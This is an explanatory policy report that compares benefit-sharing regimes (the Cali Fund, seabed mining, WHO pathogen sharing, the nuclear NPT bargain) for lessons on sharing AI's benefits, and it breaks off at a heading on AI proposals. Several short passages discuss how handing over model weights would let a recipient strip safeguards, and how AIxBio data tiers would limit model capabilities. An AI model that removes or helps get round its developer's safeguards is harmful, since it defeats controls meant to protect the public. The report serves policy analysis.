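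A 2005 contract for teff shows how the bargain works and how it can fail. Ethiopians use this grain to make injera, their staple flatbread, and it had a possible market in Europe because it contains no gluten. A Dutch company, Health and Performance Food International, obtained teff seed for trials and then negotiated with Ethiopia's biodiversity institute. Ethiopia agreed to let the company use a dozen varieties for ten years. In return, the company promised a share of its profits from selling seed, a fee based on the area it planted, and at least €20,000 a year to a fund for Ethiopian teff farmers and research.

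By the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, Ethiopia had received about €4,000. The company had also obtained a European patent on a way of processing teff flour. That patent passed to another company, which was connected to a former director and had no contract with Ethiopia. A Dutch court declared the Dutch patent invalid in 2018, but only because two businesses were in a legal dispute over it. Ethiopia had consented and obtained good terms on paper, but it would have done better with a larger payment before it handed over the seed and a clause that bound anyone who later acquired the patent.

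### What the system has paid and what it has cost

Some agreements have paid more than the one on teff. In 2019 South Africa's rooibos tea industry, which had used the Khoi and San peoples' knowledge of the plant, agreed to pay them 1.5% of the price farmers receive for it. The first annual payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000). By late 2025 India's biodiversity authority had paid out more than 1.1 billion rupees (about $12 million), but much of that came from sales of red sanders, a valuable timber, rather than from laboratory discoveries.

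Many contracts are confidential, so nobody has a full total. Permit numbers give some idea of how widely countries use the system. By late 2025, governments had registered just over 6,000 certificates showing that a user had obtained consent and agreed terms. India had issued more than half of them, and most members of the protocol had issued none.

The rules also make research harder. A taxonomist describing a new beetle may need the same permit as a company looking for a drug, and may wait months for it. In 2018, 172 scientists from 35 countries backed an article in the journal *Science* which argued that national laws under the convention were obstructing the study of the species it was meant to protect. These scientists had an interest in easier access, but the problem is real. Most samples never lead to a product, so a country that makes every researcher negotiate over possible profits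 will mostly drive away people who would never have any to share. The protocol tells governments to simplify access for non-commercial research, but they have done so unevenly.

### How sequence data got around the rules

A country can refuse to hand over a sample of an organism, but it can't take back the organism's genetic code once someone has published it as data, known as digital sequence information. A company anywhere can download a microbe's sequence from a public database, have a laboratory synthesize one of the genes, and put the gene into yeast to produce the enzyme it wants. The company never handles the microbe itself, and because many national laws cover only physical material, it may never need to ask for consent or sign a contract.

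Extending those laws to data would not have solved the problem, because a company may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design one product. No single sequence is worth much, and the databases often don't record where an organism came from. Closing the databases would have hurt researchers everywhere, including those in the countries that wanted to be paid. Pathogens are a partial exception, since vaccine makers need new samples as viruses change.

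The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided in Cali, Colombia, to leave genetic sequence data open and ask the companies that profit from it to pay into a common fund. *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the decision that created the Cali Fund, asks companies in certain industries for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue if they exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Payment does not depend on which sequences a company used, so nobody has to trace them. At least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities. A company that pays gets a certificate that it has met its obligations under the arrangement for that year.

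AI is on the list of industries, but only as part of services related to sequence data. A company that sells a protein-design model trained on genetic databases would clearly fall under this heading. Whether a developer of general-purpose models does too depends on what counts as using sequence data "indirectly", which the parties have not defined. A model that learned some biology from scientific papers might or might not qualify.

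The answer could matter a great deal because the suggested rates apply to the whole company's profits or revenue, not just those from one product. A developer with $30 billion in revenue and no profit would owe nothing at 1% of profits but $30 million at 0.1% of revenue. The decision does not settle which rate such a company should use.

### An almost empty fund

The Cali Fund began operating in February 2025. Its designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from two British companies, TierraViva AI and Prozomix, and one Belgian company, E-BIOM. Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

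By the end of 2025, the fund had received only one contribution, $1,000 from TierraViva AI, and had distributed none of it. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that the fund earned $7 in interest and paid $10 in fees, which left it with $997.

The main reason is that companies don't have to pay. The 2024 decision says only that they "should" contribute and invites governments to encourage them. A policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told The Straits Times that no country had a law encouraging companies to contribute, or was discussing one. A company that pays 1% of its profits while its competitors pay nothing puts itself at a disadvantage. Companies considering a voluntary windfall clause would face the same problem.

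Drug companies also object to the idea behind the fund. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which the industry's international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. The complaint about overlap has some merit. Companies fear paying the fund and then facing a second demand from a country that doesn't accept the fund's certificate.

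That risk comes partly from a concession to countries that supply genetic resources. Third World Network, a group that follows these negotiations, reports that India raised concerns in Cali about its sovereign rights over sequence data. After long negotiations, the parties added the phrase "without prejudice to national legislation" to the text. The phrase protects India's right to make its own rules, but it makes the certificate less valuable to companies. The fund can offer them almost nothing else in return for payment.

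At talks in Nairobi in August 2026, many developing countries objected to a lack of transparency in how the fund had been set up, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026). Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) includes an October warning from the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, that the arrangement must not become another way to digitize and sell the Global South's genetic resources without consent. If the money doesn't come, developing countries will have accepted open access to their data in exchange for very little.

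The parties had planned to set the thresholds and rates at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts there. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the draft decision submitted by the conference president, postponed most of the difficult questions. It kept the two rates as suggestions, sent a study of them to a later meeting, and created a working group to report to the following conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It also supported issuing certificates on a temporary basis to attract contributors.

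The draft would let the fund make payments before 2028 only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Companies with $15 billion in combined annual profits could provide that amount in one year by paying the suggested 1%, and the industries on the list earn far more than $15 billion.

Donors gave much more for nature in the same two weeks. The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding, including money from governments and private investors. Some governments and investors are therefore willing to pay for conservation, but hardly any company has accepted that it owes money for using sequence data.

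Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, because governments could still give companies a reason to contribute. A law requiring payment would change the result quickly. Until some countries pass one, the fund mainly shows that a simple payment formula that avoids tracing every genetic sequence does not raise money without enforcement.

### The seabed and the duty to sell technology

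Governments tried compulsory sharing for the deep seabed. In places, the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction holds potato-sized lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared this area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", which meant that no state could claim them and everyone should benefit.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed rules in 1982. It created a public mining company called the Enterprise and the International Seabed Authority, which would license mining and share the proceeds. A company that wanted a license had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

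The Enterprise had neither mining equipment nor the expertise to build it. The convention therefore required each licensed company to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market. Developing countries that mined a reserved area could demand the same. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

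Even this convention lets states withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. An AI treaty would almost certainly contain a similar exception, and governments could use it for the models they considered most dangerous. A duty to transfer AI technology might therefore apply mainly to models that developers would be willing to sell anyway.

The countries with mining technology rejected the seabed rules. President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign, objecting in particular to the compulsory transfer of private technology. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. Several industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. By late 1993, 60 countries had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect the following year, but nearly all of them were developing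 countries with no seabed mining technology and little money to run the Authority.

A 1994 agreement then removed the compulsory technology transfer. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help them get it in ways that protect intellectual property. Most industrial countries joined after this change, though the United States still has not.

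The technology clause was only one of the United States' objections. It also objected to limits on production and to its lack of influence over the Authority's decisions, and low metal prices had made mining less urgent by 1994. But the clause was among the provisions that developing countries gave up to bring the industrial countries in. They had no leverage to keep it, because a vote at the United Nations could not force anyone to hand over technology, even if it created a right to it.

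The Authority has not been able to share any mining royalties. By the end of 2025 it had signed about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody had mined commercially under them. Developing countries have received some smaller benefits. Companies with contracts train scientists from these countries. Nauru and Tonga have also used their right to the reserved areas to sponsor exploration by subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two states receive payments, but the company keeps the technology.

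Even the royalties are now in doubt. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. The head of the Authority objected that no state may authorize such mining on its own. The United States says it is not bound by a convention it never joined. If companies can choose, they have an obvious reason to prefer an American license, which doesn't oblige them to share with the world, over one from the Authority, which does. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same weakness, and it would cover few frontier developers.

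### What could countries withhold from AI developers?

A country that supplies genetic resources has some power over a company because it can refuse to provide a sample. Most countries have no equivalent power over AI developers. Controlling the supply of chips would give them some, but the countries that do so are mostly the ones from which others want a share of AI's benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes allowing only countries with approved AI regulation to import the most advanced chips, which would strengthen that control. Other countries would have to bargain with their data, markets, minerals or land.

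Data is the closest match to genetic resources, but developers have already copied much of it. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, unlike chips, is easy to share and hard to control. A developer needs to copy a web page only once, so if a country later blocks access to its websites, existing models keep what they learned. During training, a page's influence spreads across billions of parameters, and usually nobody can tell how much it contributed to a particular answer. Training data is like sequence data in being hard to trace, and a fund that charged developers a share of revenue would avoid the need to trace it. But developers would have as little reason to pay voluntarily as drug companies do.

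Countries can still withhold data they have not published, such as hospital records, crop surveys and recordings of languages with little written text. A health ministry could let a developer train on its records in exchange for money or a model that works in local languages. As the teff contract suggests, it should collect most of the payment before training, because its bargaining power drops once training is finished. But the developer might decline, since it can build a very capable model without one country's hospital records, and better performance in a small language may bring in few customers.

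Access to customers is a stronger bargaining tool for large countries. A government can threaten to block a foreign AI service or impose conditions on it, and it can repeat the threat every year. India's market is large enough to make this threat credible. By contrast, suppose 100,000 people in a poor country each pay $20 a month for a model. If the government blocked it, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose $24 million a year, or 0.08%. Twenty such countries acting together would account for 1.6% of its revenue.

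Unlike withholding a plant, blocking a service also hurts the country's own people. Students and businesses lose a tool they use, while the developer is barely affected. The threat to block a service is more credible if the country can switch to a rival's model, so competition between American and Chinese developers helps small countries bargain. That competition may also make developers on both sides more willing to offer access they would otherwise have restricted for safety.

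Minerals have already given some countries influence over American technology controls, but mainly China, which refines most of the world's rare earths. In October 2025, China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. Weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. No poor country has comparable power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and its export restrictions in 2025 raised the price, but they hurt battery makers much more than AI developers. A country that mines ore without refining it also depends on the country that does, which for many minerals is China.

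Countries can still use their minerals to gain a different kind of benefit. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built refineries there to keep their supply. Indonesia gained factories and exports because it had a very large share of the world's nickel and the buyers could move their refineries. Few countries could attract AI laboratories this way, because laboratories don't need to be near a mine.

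Land and electricity for data centers give a country more influence over AI companies, but developers can usually choose among many sites, and cheap power saves them little. The country gains influence after a company has built a data center there, because the company can't move the building and would lose money if the government raised its taxes or cut its power. But a government that seized the chips might never be able to buy more, and it would scare off other investors.

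The country can therefore best use this influence before construction, when it can make a share of the computing power a condition of the permit. A 100-megawatt data center can run roughly 70,000 H100-class chips. If the host government reserved 5% of them for local universities, hospitals and companies, these users would have access to about 3,500 chips, several times the threshold in the newest American rule on Chinese customers. The operator would keep the chips, so the country would gain useful computing power without anyone giving up control of a frontier model.

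## How do pathogen-sharing agreements trade samples for vaccines?

Vaccine makers quickly need pathogen samples from countries with outbreaks, which gives those countries bargaining power. Indonesia used this power in early 2007, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and scientists feared that it would start to spread easily between humans.

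For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to a WHO network free of charge, and the network had passed useful strains on to vaccine companies. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected after learning that the Australian company CSL had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries had already reserved much of the vaccine the world could make in a pandemic, so Indonesians would have had to wait for a vaccine made from their own virus, and its price would have been more than the country could afford. Supari claimed sovereign rights over the virus, like those the Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes over plants and microbes.

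The refusal put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else, because without fresh samples WHO's laboratories could not tell whether the virus was changing or whether tests and vaccines still matched it. Critics accused Indonesia of endangering the world to win a dispute over access. But within months WHO's members agreed to work on new rules, which they adopted in 2011.

### Contracts signed before a pandemic

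WHO's members unanimously passed the new rules, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, as a resolution, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025). A resolution does not bind governments as a treaty would, but the framework relies on contracts that bind companies. One standard contract covers laboratories inside WHO's flu network. Anyone outside the network who wants samples has to sign another, which sets out what they will give in return.

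A recipient's obligations depend on its type. KEI (2023) lists three: makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, makers of other products such as test kits, and research institutions. Vaccine makers choose from a list of options, and usually agree to donate some doses and reserve others for WHO to buy. Universities only have to consider contributing. Companies sign before a pandemic, when they do not know whether they will have a successful vaccine and rich countries are not yet competing for doses.

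Companies that use the flu network also pay WHO every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. WHO spends the money on laboratories, disease surveillance and planning, and keeps some of it for emergencies.

By December 2025, WHO had signed more than 100 contracts with recipients outside the network. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, these secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 test kits. Companies had also paid $350 million, which helped 86 countries prepare for pandemics. That is about $23 million a year, a small sum for the drug industry but far more than the voluntary Cali Fund has raised. Flu vaccine makers pay because they need the network's viruses.

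An 11% share would not protect most people. If companies made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would get 440 million, enough to give one dose to about 5% of the world's population. That could cover health workers and some of the people most likely to die.

Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. It has succeeded in collecting money and promises, but no company has yet had to hand over vaccine because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. A company's own government might also block exports of the doses, which WHO's contract with the company does not prevent. India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccine during its severe outbreak in 2021, which delayed deliveries to poorer countries that were relying on Indian factories.

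Some countries have therefore arranged additional supplies. In May 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced an agreement with CSL Seqirus, the vaccine business of the company whose work had angered Indonesia. The agreement reserves a fixed percentage of the company's pandemic flu vaccine for participating countries in Latin America and the Caribbean (PAHO, 2026).

The framework covers only flu viruses, so it excludes pathogens such as Ebola. Patients in African outbreaks supplied samples and data that helped researchers develop Ebola treatments. Shashikant (2023), in *Ebola Inequity Reinforces Need for Comprehensive Access & Benefit Sharing Mechanism*, reported that affected countries still had great difficulty getting these treatments more than two years and five outbreaks after regulators had approved them. The framework also contains little on digital sequence information.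 In 2019 WHO's members extended the contracts to some indirect uses of flu samples, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), but a company that works only from a published sequence may never have to sign one.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other pathogens and to their genetic sequences. Countries adopted it on 20 May 2025, a day after a vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions (IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*). Article 12 creates a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which must put the sharing of samples and sequences "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits.

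In the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a contract to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests for the pathogen during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. The percentages apply to production in real time, so a company could not supply its richest customers first and leave WHO's share until last.

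Companies made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had signed such contracts, WHO would have received about 2.2 billion doses that year, at least half of them free. By comparison, COVAX, the international program that supplied poorer countries, did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

But the duty applies only to participating manufacturers, and the 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm. For the level below, a public health emergency of international concern, the article requires "options" for access to products but sets no percentage. WHO used that lower level for the largest Ebola outbreaks. The article also leaves the size of companies' yearly payments, the contract terms and the definition of a covered pathogen to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it.

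### Why the annex is late

Governments were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. At the end of April, the 17-page draft had 450 brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed (KEI (2026)). On May 22 governments gave themselves another year, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the new deadline of May 2027. The ninth round of talks ended in November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and more rounds will follow from January to March (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)).

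Governments disagree most about when a company must accept binding terms. More than 80 countries, mostly African states and members of a bloc called the Group for Equity, want users to accept them before receiving a sample or a sequence. The European Union and other industrialized countries object to imposing full contracts on every user from the earliest stage of research. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), they fear that rigid rules would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to get pathogens some other way.

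Two designs have been under discussion since July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and raw data would stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and a manufacturer would have to sign contracts with both the supplier and WHO before using them. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several kinds of access. Both models would label each sample and its sequence with a permanent identifier, but they differ on whether users must register and whether users can download raw data.

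Governments also disagree about their own duties. Many developed countries want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others say they should assess the risk first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may not yet threaten anyone. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), one developing-country delegate said that countries could not accept a duty to share while richer ones refused to share benefits early in an outbreak. The objection is reasonable because doses can do the most good before an outbreak spreads.

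The talks are also unequal. A former Ethiopian health minister recalled in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier negotiations, while African countries might have one or two. The African countries coped by negotiating as a group of 47. The United States, which has the largest drug market, has left WHO, so the agreement would not bind its government.

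### Attaching the duty to sales

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong contract. Its *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes that governments require manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before registering or selling a product for the pandemic, whether or not they used WHO's samples or data to make it.

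Love argues that access to samples gives WHO too little leverage. The virus that causes COVID-19 soon spread to almost every country, so companies could get it anywhere. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Many countries have also agreed to share pathogens outside the WHO system. A company that can get a virus without giving anything in return has little reason to promise a fifth of its production.

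Restrictions on samples and sequences can also slow research. Researchers combine sequences with clinical records, protein structures, wastewater tests and other data. If each sequence comes with its own permitted uses and a duty to track where it goes, pooling them becomes difficult. AI makes tracking harder because when a model proposes a new drug, usually nobody can prove that one country's sequence was responsible. A regulator could check a contract with WHO much more easily than it could trace a sequence's contribution to a drug.

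KEI's first version of this annex was only 160 words long (KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* (2026)). Its simplicity is an advantage, but the threat to refuse registration may not be credible. A health minister who refuses to register a working vaccine during a pandemic leaves the country's own people unprotected, and the manufacturer knows it. Governments could demand the contract earlier, such as when a company registers its ordinary seasonal flu vaccine, but KEI's text rules this out by limiting the duty to products for the specific pathogen.

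Love accepts that governments might ignore the rule in an emergency, and that the rule works only if enough countries enforce it. Some governments oppose it because they do not want to police companies, or because they doubt that others would. A small country acting alone would probably lose its place in the queue. If the EU, India, Brazil and Japan all had the same requirement, few manufacturers could afford to refuse.

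### The case for "no contract, no transfer"

Developing countries reply that they would be giving up the only leverage they have in exchange for other governments' promise to use theirs. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, defends the rule "no contract, no transfer". Under the proposals it supports, companies would pay up to 1.5% of their revenue from each product that used the system's samples or sequences. A vaccine with $10 billion in annual sales would generate payments of up to $150 million a year, more than six times the flu framework's annual average from the whole industry. Companies would also have to reserve 20% of production during the lower level of emergency and license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

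South Centre argues that a system with both an open and a restricted route would soon become an open one. Suppose five countries find variants of a new virus and three publish the sequences without conditions. Companies will work with those three, and the two countries that insisted on contracts will receive nothing. Contracts could also bind a company whose government has not joined the agreement, which is very important when that government is the United States. A duty on sales could bind such a company too, but only in countries that enforce it.

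Third World Network takes a similar position. In *Bureau PABS Text Only Accommodates EU's Unreasonable Demands, Promoting Biopiracy*, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote that the March draft of the annex "effectively normalises biopiracy", meaning the use of a country's genetic resources without its consent or a fair return. In response to the claim that companies can get sequences anyway, Pakistan's delegate said that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity at the same November meeting, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

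Pakistan has a point about speed. A company that gets a well-documented sample a month before its competitors has a valuable lead, and a flu vaccine maker needs updated strains regularly. But a country's leverage depends on the disease. Indonesia's refusal got results because H5N1 viruses from Indonesia were hard to get elsewhere and rich countries were afraid of them. Few outbreaks meet both conditions. Companies could get COVID-19 samples anywhere. Ebola rarely threatens rich countries, so its treatments earn little and a company may not mind going without a sample.

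The two approaches are compatible. South Centre also wants governments to make sure companies under their jurisdiction sign and honor their contracts, and Love would let WHO keep separate contracts for samples and data. A duty on sales would give better protection against a virus that spreads everywhere, as long as large markets enforced it. Until those markets agree to enforce it, developing countries have good reason to keep their contracts over samples.

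### Where a duty on AI developers could attach

Governments can similarly require an AI developer to sign a benefit-sharing agreement either before it receives an input, such as hospital records, chips or a data center site, or before it sells a model in their country.

| | Duty attached to an input | Duty attached to market entry |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer signs | Before it gets the data, chips or building permit | Before it sells the model or service |
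| What officials have to check | Whether the developer used the input | Whether the developer has a contract |
| Who has the leverage | Countries with something scarce | Large markets, or many small ones together |
| Does it cover a model kept inside the company? | Yes, if the company needed the input | No |
| Does it cover open weights? | Yes, if the developer used the input | Only if a company sells a service based on them |

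Making benefit-sharing a condition of market entry avoids the problem of tracing training data. Most countries have no chips to withhold, but any country could set this condition because every country has some customers.

The difficulty is again getting enough countries to act together. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in annual revenue, and a group of countries accounts for a fifth of it. If they all required the same contract, refusing would cost the developer $6 billion a year in sales. It would probably sign a contract that cost $600 million, unless those sales brought in less profit than that. Blocking one AI service is also less dangerous than refusing a vaccine in a pandemic, especially if a competitor has signed, so the threat to block it is more believable than the threat in KEI's proposal.

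A benefit-sharing duty that begins when a developer sells a model does not apply to models kept inside the company. A developer could use its most capable model to design drugs or improve its own software without ever offering it to customers. Stricter safety restrictions widen this gap by keeping more models off the market. A contract over inputs, such as one that reserves a share of a data center's chips for local users, would apply regardless of what the developer released.

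A contract's safety also depends on what it demands. WHO would receive finished doses, which protect people without giving anyone the means to cause a pandemic. The nearest equivalents in AI are money and finished work, such as repairs to a hospital's software. A contract that demanded the newest model's weights would undo the developer's restrictions, whether it offered market entry, data or chips in return.

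### When the samples themselves are dangerous

Pathogen sharing has its own conflict between benefits and safety, because the samples and sequences that help companies make vaccines could also help someone make a weapon. In 2005 scientists rebuilt the 1918 flu virus from its genetic sequence. In 2011 a Dutch team altered an Indonesian strain of H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked that the study's key details go only to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for the same mutations in birds. Officials found no workable way to do this, and the board later supported publication.

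Article 12 requires the new system to respect laws on biosecurity and the export of pathogens, so it does not give every country a right to every sample. AI is another reason for caution, because a model can learn from data about many viruses and help people who could not have interpreted that data themselves. Developers already make some models refuse biology requests. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed limiting what models can learn in the first place.

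*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarizes a proposal to sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and access would become stricter as data became more useful for building dangerous capabilities. The controls would concentrate on new virology data, especially from experiments that connect changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it escapes immunity.

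Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do with viruses. The protein model ESM3 did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers trained it without viral proteins, and the DNA model Evo 2 did similarly worse when its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This would also make the models less useful to a scientist designing a vaccine. A related report from the biosecurity group NTI proposes restricting access to the models instead, with more checks on users as the risk increases. Developers could offer a risky model through a supervised service, which would let more scientists use it than if they kept it private.

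All of these limits are harder to defend during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that tiered access can then conflict with the need to share data quickly and widely. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* calls this conflict a "genuine tension". Bloomfield and colleagues' focus on experimental data should help, because a laboratory could publish the sequence of a new virus while restricting experiments that show how to make it spread faster. But vaccine makers may need some of those experiments. If a new mutation lets the virus escape immunity, they have to know before they choose a strain, and a two-week check of their credentials would delay production by two weeks.

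Governments could reduce the delay by approving laboratories in advance, much as companies sign agreements under the flu framework before a pandemic. A laboratory in Jakarta or Kinshasa that had already passed its checks could receive restricted data on the first day of an outbreak. Governments would have to include laboratories in the countries where outbreaks are likely to begin, and help them meet the security requirements.

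Developing countries' demands partly overlap with this safety proposal. South Centre wants every institution that uses the sequence databases to register so that WHO can identify who owes payment. Biosecurity experts also want to know who is using dangerous data. The federated model, which keeps raw data with the supplying country, resembles Britain's OpenSAFELY, a privacy system cited by Bloomfield and colleagues that lets researchers analyze health records without downloading them. KEI's preference for open data is harder to reconcile with tiers, although Love would allow registration where it proves useful.

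Registration for payment would still not be enough for safety, because it admits anyone who accepts the terms, including someone planning an attack. Tiered access has to exclude some people, and reviewers may judge a poorly equipped laboratory too risky even if its country supplied the virus. That country would then have much the same complaint as Indonesia did in 2007, and could likewise withhold its samples.

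## Can shared benefits persuade countries to accept limits on AI?

A country with no viruses, minerals or large market to bargain with can still promise not to build a dangerous technology, or to help keep it from others, in return for a share of the technology's peaceful benefits. Most proposals for such a deal on AI copy the one governments made on nuclear technology.

### The nuclear bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower made the offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then helped other countries build research reactors and train scientists. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and carries out inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

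In 1968, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned the offer into a trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work toward disarmament, with no deadline.

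*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would only stop nuclear weapons from spreading, with no promise to share technology. Countries without weapons, including allies of both superpowers, refused to accept a permanent lower status for nothing in return. The superpowers needed their signatures, because some of these countries were on a 1958 American intelligence list of those that could build a bomb within ten years, so they agreed to promise technology. Other scholars doubt that this was a real trade, because the United States did not feel bound to help countries that joined and kept helping some that did not. Even so, the treaty might not have passed without the promise.

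India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed the danger of sharing technology on trust. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in the test and called the explosion peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, and the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. Stafford and Trager cite research showing that most major suppliers afterward helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and that this condition persuaded some countries to join the NPT.

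### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program, especially if they felt threatened, and more likely to acquire a weapon. Civilian programs train engineers and provide equipment that a weapons program can use. But he also found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made a country less likely to start a weapons program.

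Fuhrmann's critics objected that a signed agreement doesn't show how much help a country received. A government might also seek civilian help because it already wants a bomb, in which case its ambition would explain part of the link between help and weapons. Matthew Kroenig found that the danger came from a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs and uranium enrichment plants. Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programs had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because other governments could more easily detect and punish an attempt.

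Civilian nuclear help can greatly raise the risk of weapons programs even if most recipients never seek a weapon. Suppose it triples a country's chance of starting a program, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year. Over 30 years, the chance rises from about 6% to 16%, so about five out of six recipients still don't start one in that time. Whether the bargain was worthwhile depends on how many countries would have started a program without it. The statistics cannot show this, because the same countries often received help, joined the treaty and had a nuclear-armed ally.

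Nuclear weapons have still spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

Many developing countries feel they kept their side of the nuclear bargain and received too little in return. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation relies on voluntary contributions and has a target of roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or less than €700,000 each. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) warns that countries will accept a similar deal on AI only if access is "real, funded, and early".

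Nuclear technology also has a clearer boundary between peaceful and military use than AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. AI has no equivalent measurement. A country that received the weights of Claude Fable 5 could remove the safeguards and have the abilities of the restricted Claude Mythos 5.

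### The proposals for AI

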